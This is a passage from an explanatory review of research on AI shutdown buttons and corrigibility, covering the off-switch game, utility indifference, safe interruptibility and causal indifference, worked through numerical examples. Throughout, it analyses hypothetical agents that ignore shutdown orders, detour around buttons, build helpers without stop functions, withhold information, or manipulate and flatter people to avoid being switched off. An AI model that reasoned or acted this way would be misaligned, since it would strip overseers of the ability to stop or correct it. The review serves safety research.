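| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

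Now suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The robot therefore acts without asking her half of the time, even though its goals are identical to hers and she is perfectly rational.

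The robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues prove that telling the human more can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best robot always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best robot runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The pair can then run the code in every case except the one that would crash the computer, but only if the robot stops asking about that one kind of code.

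Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less, and so can improving its communication with the human. If the robot could tell the human everything it had seen, it could always defer. But if it has only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn a robot that always defers into one that hardly ever does.

These results hold even in a version where the human infers nothing from whether the robot asks her. A better-informed human can still lead the robot to defer less. She can also end up with a lower payoff than if she had known less, in which case the robot has a reason to withhold information from her.

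Although the robot's behaviour gives the human the highest payoff available, Garber and colleagues worry that the robot may be avoiding shutdown to maximise a payoff function that leaves out some of what she cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in the real world. The problem in the File Deletion Game would disappear if the robot could tell the human "this is modern code", so the example matters most for an AI that knows far more than it could ever communicate. Garber and colleagues expect the most worrying systems to be like this.

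### A robot that is too sure

In all of these games, the robot has the right probabilities. If it is overconfident about the papers, the error rate it will tolerate in its owner falls quickly:

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Owner's error rate at which it stops asking |
|---|---|
| 75% (correct) | 40% |
| 90% | about 18% |
| 99% | about 2% |
| 99.9% | about 0.2% |

At 99%, the robot expects a benefit of 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 and a harm of 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. The threshold for the human's error rate is therefore 0.08 ÷ 4.04, or just under 2%, and few people err that rarely about their own papers.

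Arguing with a robot that is 99% sure the papers are rubbish wouldn't help much. If an owner who makes mistakes 5% of the time managed to refuse, the robot would still be 84% sure, and it needs to be only two thirds sure to prefer throwing them out.

This robot is overconfident, but enough evidence could correct it because it assigns a 1% probability to her needing the papers. With some errors, the robot assigns the truth zero probability, which no amount of evidence can change.

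### A sign error in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies an error that the robot can't unlearn. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human values from what she does. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human's preferences that only she knows. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human first tells the robot which action to take, and the robot assumes that she gives the best advice more than 99% of the time. A correctly built robot takes her advice because it can infer θ from it.

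However, there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That formula gives 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she tells it. It does this even though it has the right prior over θ and reasons correctly. In 5% of games, the sign error coincides with θ = 1 and she loses 50, which lowers the average value of the game by 2.5. Even if every other game were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no policy she could follow makes the game worth playing.

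That verdict depends partly on the numbers. If sign errors affected fewer than about 6% of robots, a human who gave good advice would benefit on average. The more important question is whether an off switch would help, and the answer doesn't depend on how common the errors are.

Carey adds a button that lets the human order the robot to shut down after it chooses the risky action but before any harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, and its formula implies that shutting down is never the right choice, so it concludes that the order must be one of the human's rare mistakes. It ignores the order, and the loss of 2.5 remains.

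Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to. The human can now succeed by always recommending the safe action and always ordering a shutdown if the robot reaches the button. A correct robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky action but shuts down on the way and earns 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The override works only while the robot has to pass the button. If there is another route to the risky action, the faulty robot takes it, because it knows that it would have to obey an order to shut down and that she might give one. The loss of 2.5 returns. Carey then tries two ways of changing the robot's rewards so that it won't want to take the detour:

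| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the human win? |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky action | No |
| Button, with the robot free to ignore it | Ignores the order | No |
| Hard-coded override | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 on average |
| Override, with a route round the button | Takes the detour | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the correct robot | No, the game is worth 0 |
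| The same, with utility indifference, if the detour costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, with utility indifference, if the detour pays a little | Takes the detour | No |

Under the form of utility indifference that Carey tests, a robot that shuts down receives the utility it would have expected from continuing after it reached the button. The prospect of shutdown therefore gives it no reason to avoid the button, and it takes the direct route if avoiding the button is even slightly worse. But it avoids the button if doing so brings any benefit, however small. Carey thinks such a benefit is just as realistic, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts or its share of the computer. The same reasoning applies to a robot that could remove its shutdown components or hand its work to a helper without them.

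A more careful version would keep the robot exactly indifferent at every moment between avoiding shutdown and accepting it, so it would often have no preferred action. Designers could add a rule that it defers to the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent wherever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so it would defer nearly all the time, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

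The theorems about deference assume that the robot's beliefs about human values are correct, so they don't apply to these robots. Carey argues that this makes the theorems least useful when people most need a shutdown button, because the button is meant to work after everything else has gone wrong. He grants that any button needs some part of the machine to function, and wants that part to be a small module that programmers can check thoroughly. Even if the system's reward function and prior are wrong, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks someone could probably build such a design within the CIRL framework.

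### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Soares and colleagues rejected uncertainty as a route to corrigibility in 2015, the year before the off-switch game. They imagine an agent whose task is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, but which is uncertain what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can simply tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent does have an incentive to learn from people, including whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it would still resist being turned off by anyone trying to stop it from drugging people.

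This agent has the same defect as Carey's faulty robot. It is uncertain about a quantity in a formula, but not about the formula itself. When people object, the agent can treat the objection as evidence about which drug they would prefer, but not as evidence that it shouldn't be drugging them at all.

Soares and colleagues call the example overly simplistic, and by itself it shows only that narrow uncertainty fails. In the off-switch game, *U* is the action's actual value to the human. A robot with a good prior over *U* would give considerable weight to the possibility that drugging everyone is a disaster and would ask first.

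Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, has an objection that applies to broader uncertainty as well. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose people tell an AI that it should let them shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. The AI can agree and still judge it better to stay on, study them until it has learned everything it can about the goal, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has fully updated on the evidence, nothing they could say would change its mind, so it has no reason to defer.

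*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a reply from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that people believe they have programmed to pursue their preferences, but that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. While the AI isn't quite sure which colour that is, it has a reason to consult people about colour, but none to listen when they object to the paperclips. Once it knows the colour, it has no reason to consult them at all.

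Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found a similar tendency in a model with many rounds. In each round a human gives the robot an order, and the robot decides whether to obey, treating her orders as evidence of what she wants. The best robot would always obey a perfectly rational human, but if she makes mistakes, it disobeys some of her orders and does better for her than a blindly obedient robot would. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one she could have given.

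If the robot has correctly learned whether the human needs the papers, it will throw them out only if she doesn't, so she loses nothing when it stops deferring to her. Fully updated deference is therefore dangerous only if the robot can finish learning with the wrong answer. People who press the objection mostly accept this. They expect the learning to go wrong, and they want corrigibility as a fallback for when it does. Uncertainty can't provide that fallback, because it runs out as the robot finishes learning, whether or not its answer is right.

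### Broader priors, and a test for narrow ones

The natural reply is to give the robot a prior broad enough to include the truth. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, which Russell co-authored, contains some evidence for this. In its simulations, the human's preferences depend on ten features of each action, and the robot tries to learn how much she cares about each one. Some robots consider too few features, and others consider irrelevant ones as well.

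The robots that lacked features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse for their owner than blind obedience would. For example, a robot might judge papers by their age and condition but not by whether they are signed. When its owner tells it to keep a tattered old contract, it can't find a preference that would explain the order, so the order looks like a mistake. The robots with irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct list, and they still eventually learned to do as well for their owner as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who want to err on the side of obedience should give a robot a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

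Carey's game shows that a slightly broader prior can make the faulty robot obey a shutdown order. Suppose the robot gave just a 5% probability to its formula having the wrong sign. A sensible human would order a shutdown half of the time if the sign were wrong, but at most one time in 200, by mistake, if it were right. On receiving the order, the robot would become about 84% sure that its formula was wrong, and it would shut down.

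That robot is safe because someone anticipated sign errors. Carey responds to the case for broad priors by arguing that, to be corrigible in general, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer, so programmers would have to use approximations. They would have to implement these without bugs and choose ones that still let the system learn whatever turned out to be important in unforeseen circumstances.

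Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is too narrow. The method uses a robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders it has received, without a prior. After a single order, this robot obeys as long as the order makes sense under some set of preferences it can represent. So if many of the human's orders make no sense under any of those preferences, the robot's model is probably missing something.

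In the simulations, the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it also checks whether it would have obeyed anyway if that order had been the first. If it would have refused more than a few, it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. This robot did better for the human than one without the test when its model was missing features, and just as well when no features were missing.

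Another advantage of this kind of robot is that its decisions don't change if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, provided that she errs in the noisily rational way the model assumes. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over everything it believes, lacks this protection. It also may not obey a sensible first order, so the test wouldn't work for it. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may therefore do better with an approximation than with the theoretical optimum.

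Carey constructs a case in which a robot passes the test and is still dangerous. In each round a human chooses between a good action and a bad one, but a programming error makes the robot record both as the same action. The human orders the good action every time. The robot sees only one possible action, correctly predicts that she will order it, and concludes that its model is perfect. Once the trial period ends, it starts choosing for itself and performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, it never obeys a shutdown order again.

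The test detects orders that the robot can't explain, so it misses any error that leaves the robot with a satisfying explanation. It would probably catch the robot that ignores signatures, but not the one that confuses two actions.

### Whether the robot would want to know

Neth, a philosopher, questions the robot's reasoning rules rather than its values. The argument from the value of information holds only for an ideal reasoner, and Neth gives two reasons why even a well-designed AI might reject free information.

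Designers may want an agent that gives special weight to the worst possible outcomes, as many people do. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, describes such agents. They sometimes prefer not to learn something, even if learning it is free, because the evidence might be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also avoid information.

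Suppose that, in the box-of-papers example, a cautious robot squares the probability of doing better than each possible outcome, so that a 75% chance of an improvement counts as only about 56%. If its owner errs 30% of the time, an ordinary robot would ask her, since asking is worth 1.5. The cautious robot gives so much weight to the small chance that she mistakenly approves the loss of papers she needs that asking has a slightly negative value, so it switches itself off. At least in this example, caution makes the robot useless rather than dangerous.

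A referee suggested to Neth that if agents like these are risky to build, perhaps nobody should build them. Neth calls this reasonable but thinks it has a drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to share that attitude.

The other reason is that Good's proof requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and an AI may not be. Computer scientists have shown that exact updating, and even approximate updating, is intractable in general. A sufficiently advanced AI would also know that it is a physical system whose updating could malfunction. Neth shows that an agent with even the slightest doubt of this kind should refuse free information in at least one situation.

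Neth proves only that such situations exist, not that they are common. In the one-round game, the human makes the decision, so how well the robot updates afterward does not affect the value of asking. The doubt matters more for a robot that asks a question and then decides for itself.

Neth's last objection holds even for an ideal reasoner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that when the robot defers, it gets the human's actual decision. Rob, the assistant in Neth's hotel example, might instead hear Alice over a noisy line and sometimes mistake a yes for a no, or the reverse. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that she would like the expensive hotel, so that booking at once is worth 40 and asking a rational Alice is worth 40.5. If the line garbles one answer in fifty, asking is worth only 39.68. By its own calculation, Rob then does better to book without asking, even though Alice knows exactly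 what she wants and would answer truthfully.

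## Utility indifference: removing the agent's stake in the button

In the off-switch game, a robot leaves its switch alone only while it expects to gain from the human's decision. Utility indifference makes shutdown worth exactly as much to the robot as carrying on, so it doesn't rely on such a gain. If this works, the robot has no stake in whether the button is pressed, even if its other goals are badly wrong.

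### The person with the detonator

Armstrong begins his 2010 report with an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands. Its makers have someone in a room with a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the first hint that it is turning against them. This doesn't stop a sufficiently clever AI, which only has to get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. But suppose the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as the success of its plan. Seizing the detonator would then gain it nothing and add a step that could go wrong. The AI would most likely leave the detonator alone, and the person in the room could still use it.

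The direct way to get this result is to set the utility of destruction equal to the utility of a successful rebellion. But the designers would have to know how much the AI values rebellion, and if they knew that, they could make rebellion worthless to it. Armstrong therefore looks for a correction that works even if nobody can interpret the AI's utility function.

He picks a chance event with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, that can set off the explosives. He then groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, *U*(*E*₀) is the average utility of the worlds where the outcome is 0, and *U*(*E*₁) is the average where it is 1. Worlds with outcome 0 keep their old utility *u*, and worlds with outcome 1 get a new one:

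*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀).

If the average utility is 10 for outcome 0 and −5 for outcome 1, utility indifference adds 15 to the utility of every world with outcome 1. Both outcomes now average 10, so until the event happens, the AI makes the same decisions however likely each outcome is. The AI still ranks the worlds with outcome 1 in the same order.

Armstrong prefers an event like a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant. If the AI worked out in advance that outcome 0 was impossible, the correction would require averaging over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. An off switch doesn't easily meet these conditions, because a clever machine might well be able to predict or influence a person's decision to press it.

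He also considers an AI that rewrites itself. He expects it to keep the correction in any new utility function unless the correction puts it at a disadvantage, but he doesn't think this is guaranteed. For example, the AI might raise the value of rebellion in worlds where the chance event never happens.

Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection developed the idea further. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the 2015 method as automatically giving the agent "compensatory rewards" to cancel the bias that a single interruption might cause. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, tried a variation of this on the shutdown button.

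### A fixed reward for shutting down

The model in Soares and colleagues has three steps. The agent takes a first action, *a*₁, which can include tampering with the button. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, *a*₂, in which it obeys or disobeys.

The programmers have two utility functions to combine: *N* (for normal operation), which is their untrusted draft of their own goals, and *S*, which rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues take *S* as given, although they think it would be hard to write. For example, an agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of the machinery at once, but if it had to take the building down first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days.

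The simplest combination uses *N* if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. If *c* is too low, the agent will give something up to make a press less likely (Theorem 1), and if *c* is too high, it will do the same to make a press more likely (Theorem 2).

Suppose the household robot is about to throw out the box of old papers, an errand worth 1 under *N*. There is a 50% chance that its owner will press the button first. The robot can hide the remote control, which lowers the chance of a press to 25%, or knock over a vase to alarm her, which raises it to 75%. Either action wastes time, which lowers the value of the errand to 0.9. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5*c*, hiding the remote is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25*c*, and breaking the vase is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75*c*.

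| Reward for shutting down (*c*) | Leave the button alone | Hide the remote | Break the vase | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Hide the remote |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.925 | 0.975 | Leave it alone |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.175 | 1.725 | Break the vase |

The robot leaves the button alone as long as *c* is between 0.7 and 1.1. If the tricks cost only 0.01, that range shrinks to between 0.97 and 1.01. If they cost nothing, the robot leaves the button alone only when the reward is exactly 1. This is also the only shutdown value at which a robot in the off-switch game tolerates a switch that goes off at random.

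Soares and colleagues point out that in this simple case the designers could set *c* to the most utility the agent can get without a press. But the designers may not know that maximum when they build the agent, and it will change over time. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a lot to lose from shutdown. If its prospects collapse instead, it would prefer that the button be pressed so that it gets *c*.

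### A correction that keeps up

The remedy is to recalculate the reward from the agent's own expectations. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is *N*. If somebody does, it is *S* + *f*(*a*₁), where

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*N* | no press; *a*₁] − E[*S* | press; *a*₁].

Each term is an expected value given that the agent has taken *a*₁. The first is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from *S* after a press, so it has no reason to cause one.

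Suppose *S* gives the robot 5 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on after a press. If the robot leaves the button alone, it expects 1 from *N* without a press and 5 from *S* with one, so the correction is 1 − 5 = −4. If its owner presses the button, shutting down is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and carrying on is worth 0 − 4 = −4, so the robot shuts down. By Theorem 3, it always will, as long as shutting down scores higher under *S*. The correction depends only on the first action, so it adds the same amount to every second action and can't change which one is best.

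Theorem 4 concerns the first action. After a press, the agent expects E[*S* | press; *a*₁] plus the correction. The correction's penalty cancels that expectation and leaves its bonus, E[*N* | no press; *a*₁]. The agent expects the same amount if nobody presses, so the first action has this value regardless of how likely a press is. Leaving the button alone is worth 1 to the robot, while hiding the remote and breaking the vase are worth 0.9 each. Even if either trick lowered the value by only a millionth, the robot would still leave the button alone.

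Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Until the agent observes a press, it acts exactly like one that maximises *N* and believes that nobody will ever press the button.

This gives the programmers most of what they asked for, but it also makes the agent plan as if a press were impossible. For example, the agent would bet its owner's savings against a penny that nobody will press the button, because it would lose only if someone pressed it, and the correction would then make up for the loss.

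### Helpers without an off switch

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. By Theorem 6, it won't accept even the smallest loss in *N* to do so, no matter how low machines that keep going score on *S*.

The household robot has the same problem if it builds a helper to carry the box. Suppose giving the helper a stop function takes time that lowers the robot's utility by 0.001. Without one, the helper will keep going after someone presses the button, which scores −1,000 under *S*.

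| | Helper with a stop function | Helper without one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected *N* if nobody presses | 0.999 | 1 |
| Expected *S* if somebody presses | 5 | −1,000 |
| Correction | −4.001 | 1,001 |
| Total if somebody presses | 0.999 | 1 |

The robot leaves out the stop function. The disaster after a press does not lower its expected utility, because the penalty subtracts whatever it expects from *S*, and subtracting −1,000 adds 1,000. So the robot expects full compensation for any damage its preparations do to a later shutdown.

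The article on utility indifference in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and draws the general lesson that one should "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The objection applies to the agent's own code as well as to its helpers, since an agent that can rewrite itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function. The simpler version that Carey tested has the same weakness.

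Soares and colleagues think this failure will be hard to fix because two of their five desiderata conflict. A true maximiser of *N* would save the 0.001, but keeping successors obedient takes time and effort, and it isn't clear how much an agent should devote to it. An agent told to do it "at all costs" might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but agents built on it still act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

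### The arm that presses the button on tails

The correction has another flaw when the agent can make the button press depend on a chance event that affects its payoff. Suppose *N* gives an agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent will learn the result of the toss and whether the button has been pressed at the same moment. It can watch, or it can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

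By Theorem 4, the value of each option is the average of *N* over the cases where the button stays unpressed. If the agent just watches, heads and tails are equally likely in those cases, so the value is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if that lowered *N* by 4, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

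This is consistent with the result that the agent gives up nothing to influence the button, because Theorem 4 measures losses by the average of *N* when nobody presses. The agent won't give anything up just to make a press more or less likely, but it will do so to move bad outcomes into the cases where someone presses, because the bonus then compensates it as if those outcomes hadn't happened.

The agent also has the opposite incentive. If it found an arm that pressed the button on heads, it would remove the arm, which would otherwise leave only tails among the cases where the button isn't pressed. Soares and colleagues worry that a more capable agent, knowing its programmers would shut it down after an event that *N* rates as very good news, would have an incentive to change the programmers. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might again do harm to get someone to press it, this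 time whenever its luck was bad.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". They suspect the flaw can be fixed by having the agent consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of averaging over the cases in which nobody does.

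The construction in Armstrong's 2010 report avoids this flaw if the coin lands before the chance event. It corrects each history separately, so worlds where the coin lands tails get compensation only at the tails rate, and the AI gains nothing by linking the explosives to the coin. Soares and colleagues use one correction for heads and tails together, which makes the arm worthwhile.

### Interruptions and learning

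Orseau and Armstrong ask the narrower question of whether interruptions distort what an agent learns. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns a bigger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors and sort boxes, which isn't what its owners want.

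Unlike Soares and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward, and they want to stop the interruptions from spoiling it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes making an interruption part of the agent instead of part of its environment. When the operator presses the button, another policy temporarily controls the agent's actions, as if the agent had decided to follow it. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if the bias from interruptions disappears over time, so that the agent ends up choosing what would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. This is close to the behaviour in Theorem 5, but it comes from how the agent learns, without any added reward for shutting down.

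The agent also has to explore. If every press worked from the start, it might never learn what would have happened without the presses. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some presses fail, and require the chance that a press takes effect to rise towards certainty over time.

They show that an agent that takes interruptions fully into account can learn to avoid them. In a small example, the agent chooses between two routes. The first earns 1 per step but may be interrupted, and the agent earns nothing during an interruption. The second earns 0.9 per step and has no interruptions. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so the second route is worth 1.8 in total. The first is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 once at least half of the button presses take effect. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore takes the second route, while a safely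 interruptible agent still learns to prefer the first.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible under the usual conditions for learning properly. It rates an action by the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if the agent then does something else. An interruption therefore doesn't distort the rating by changing what the agent does next. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it can learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

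They also prove that even an ideal agent, which learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. They present this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

Arbital's article objects that these agents tolerate interruptions because they can't foresee them. A Q-learner assumes that it will always take the best action, so it can't anticipate being interrupted or plan to prevent it. A more general intelligence would probably understand that shutdown gets in the way of its goals. The result also doesn't cover agents that can modify themselves. The article criticizes the press for reporting the paper as a general solution to building off switches, which, according to the article, neither author is known to have claimed.

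This objection seems right about the result's scope. Safe interruptibility solves a real problem for machines that learn from experience, but it doesn't provide a way to give an off switch to a machine that can work out what the switch does.

### Giving the pressed case a fixed weight

One way to make an agent care whether its helpers respond to the button is to drop the correction and give the pressed and unpressed cases fixed weights. For example, an agent might give 75% of the weight to how well it does by *N* if nobody presses the button and 25% to how well it does by *S* if somebody does, whatever the real chance of a press. Because *S* is no longer subtracted, a helper that ignores the button lowers the plan's score.

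The agent still manages the news. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if it hits. The button then stays unpressed only if the asteroid misses, so the agent acts as if its commitment had reduced the chance of an impact to 25%. By the same reasoning, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

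Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a change that addresses this. The agent imagines that something outside its control has set the button to "unpressed", with everything before that moment unchanged, instead of looking only at the cases where nobody happens to press it. Statisticians call this a causal intervention. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse a version that they credit to Taylor and call causal indifference. The agent chooses the plan with the highest sum of *N* with the button set to unpressed and *S* with the button set to pressed.

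Causal indifference fixes both failures in the examples above. Setting the button to unpressed doesn't change how the coin landed, so using the arm is worth 5, the same as watching, and the agent won't use it if doing so loses any utility. The helper with a stop function is worth 0.999 + 5 = 5.999, while the one without is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999, so the robot adds the stop function. Carey and Everitt confirm that, in general, causally indifferent agents prepare for a shutdown instruction and don't create helpers that would disobey it, provided an obedient plan exists.

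The agent still plans without regard to the real chance that someone will press the button. If *S* depends only on whether everything stops, the agent will still bet its owner's savings against a penny that nobody will press it. Designers also have to decide how much *S* counts relative to *N*, which determines how many resources the agent will put into a stop function. Arbital's article suggests that such an agent might also misbehave because it ignores how the button is connected to the rest of the world, and so may give the real world little or no probability.

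### Events that the agent can't influence

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) approach the problem through the choice of event. They call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. It also loses 1 whenever it asks for identification. A human checks its wristband decisions 1% of the time, and the robot loses 1 if the check finds that it wrongly gave out or refused a wristband.

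Half of the visitors are adults, and the robot guesses correctly from their looks two thirds of the time. It earns about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

One remedy is to base the reward for drinks on whether the visitor *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. The robot can't change that, so it goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this doesn't help if people want to use the event to control the robot in the real world. An off switch built this way would respond to whether people would have pressed it in some other situation, not to whether they press it now.

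Their other remedy is to reward the robot for drinks only on the basis of the human checks, which it can't influence or reliably predict. It then has to treat every visitor as someone a human may have checked, so it again serves only people it believes are adults. The checks must be statistically independent of how well the robot scores on the relevant reward. The arm in the coin-toss example breaks this kind of independence, so the method works only where the agent can't build such an arm.

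Armstrong and O'Rourke also use a correction much like *f*(*a*₁) to move an agent from one reward to another at a set time. They admit that the correction isn't stable, because an agent wouldn't expect to gain or lose any reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the second reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. This works for a change that is certain to happen. If the change depended on a button, the same small stake would generally make the agent care whether anyone pressed it.

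### A human who no longer wants to press

An agent with no interest in the button may still affect the person who has to press it. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. Flattery might keep the user talking for longer and also make her less likely to notice that she would be better off without the chatbot. Indifference removes any reason to flatter her to prevent a shutdown, but the chatbot still has a reason to flatter her to prolong the conversation.

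Carey and Everitt set three conditions for what they call shutdown instructability:

1. The agent is obedient, so it and all its helpers shut down whenever the human asks.
2. It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her.
3. It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down wouldn't leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

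An agent that meets all three conditions provably does the human no harm on average. It may still manipulate her in other ways, as long as it does enough good to make up for it. For example, it might cure cancer while talking her into giving it more computing power.

Utility indifference produces a weaker form of this behaviour, in which the agent obeys the instructions that actually arise but might not obey others. Even that requires several assumptions. The plan that is best when nobody presses the button must happen to leave the human vigilant and the agent still able to obey. Every instruction must have some chance of occurring, and shutting down must never be harmful on average. Causal indifference produces the full form of obedience whenever some obedient plan exists, but Carey and Everitt still have to assume that the agent will be cautious and leave the human vigilant.

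They give a case in which that assumption fails. A human is equally likely to want an AI shut down or left on, and she asks for what she wants unless the AI manipulates her. If it does, she may not ask for a shutdown she wants, which lowers her utility by 4. Manipulation also brings the AI a small extra reward. Both the utility-indifferent and the causally indifferent agent manipulate her, then obey whatever she says. Her average utility is −0.25, so she would have been better off if the AI had simply shut down.

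Carey and Everitt conclude that none of the earlier proposals they examine reliably produces shutdown instructability. Their own algorithm maximises the agent's reward subject to all three conditions, so it succeeds by definition whenever some plan meets them. But vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and a designer who could specify that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the conditions, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or by training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

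Soares and colleagues had already suggested in 2015 that perhaps no simple combination of *N* and *S* could satisfy all five desiderata. They thought a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but they didn't know what could replace it.

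## The shutdown theorems: what follows from ordinary-looking preferences

Utility indifference gives an agent a specially designed utility function. Thornley instead asks what an agent will do about its shutdown button if its preferences meet a few general conditions, whether or not any utility function describes them. He calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how a rational person would. He wants them also to work out how artificial agents ought to choose and how to build agents that choose that way.

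An agent that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted, so it would need no special provision for shutdown. Thornley doubts that developers can count on building one, because there is no simple formula for what people prefer and the engineers who train the most capable systems have little idea what goes on inside them. He adds that people's wishes may change, and that an agent built to serve their old wishes might then be hard to redirect. With a working shutdown button, they could turn it off and build another.

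### Three actions

In Thornley's framework, the agent takes an action at each time step. Each action gives it a lottery over *trajectories*, his word for full histories of states and actions, and the agent ranks actions by ranking these lotteries. The framework resembles the standard model of reinforcement learning but has no reward function, because the agent has already been trained.

The First Theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options:

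- **Leave** the button alone. The agent believes that someone will press it with probability *g*.
- **Prevent**, or try to stop anyone pressing it. The probability falls to *f*.
- **Cause**, or try to get someone to press it. The probability rises to *h*.

The household robot with the box of old papers faces this kind of choice when it can leave the button alone, hide the remote control, or break a vase.

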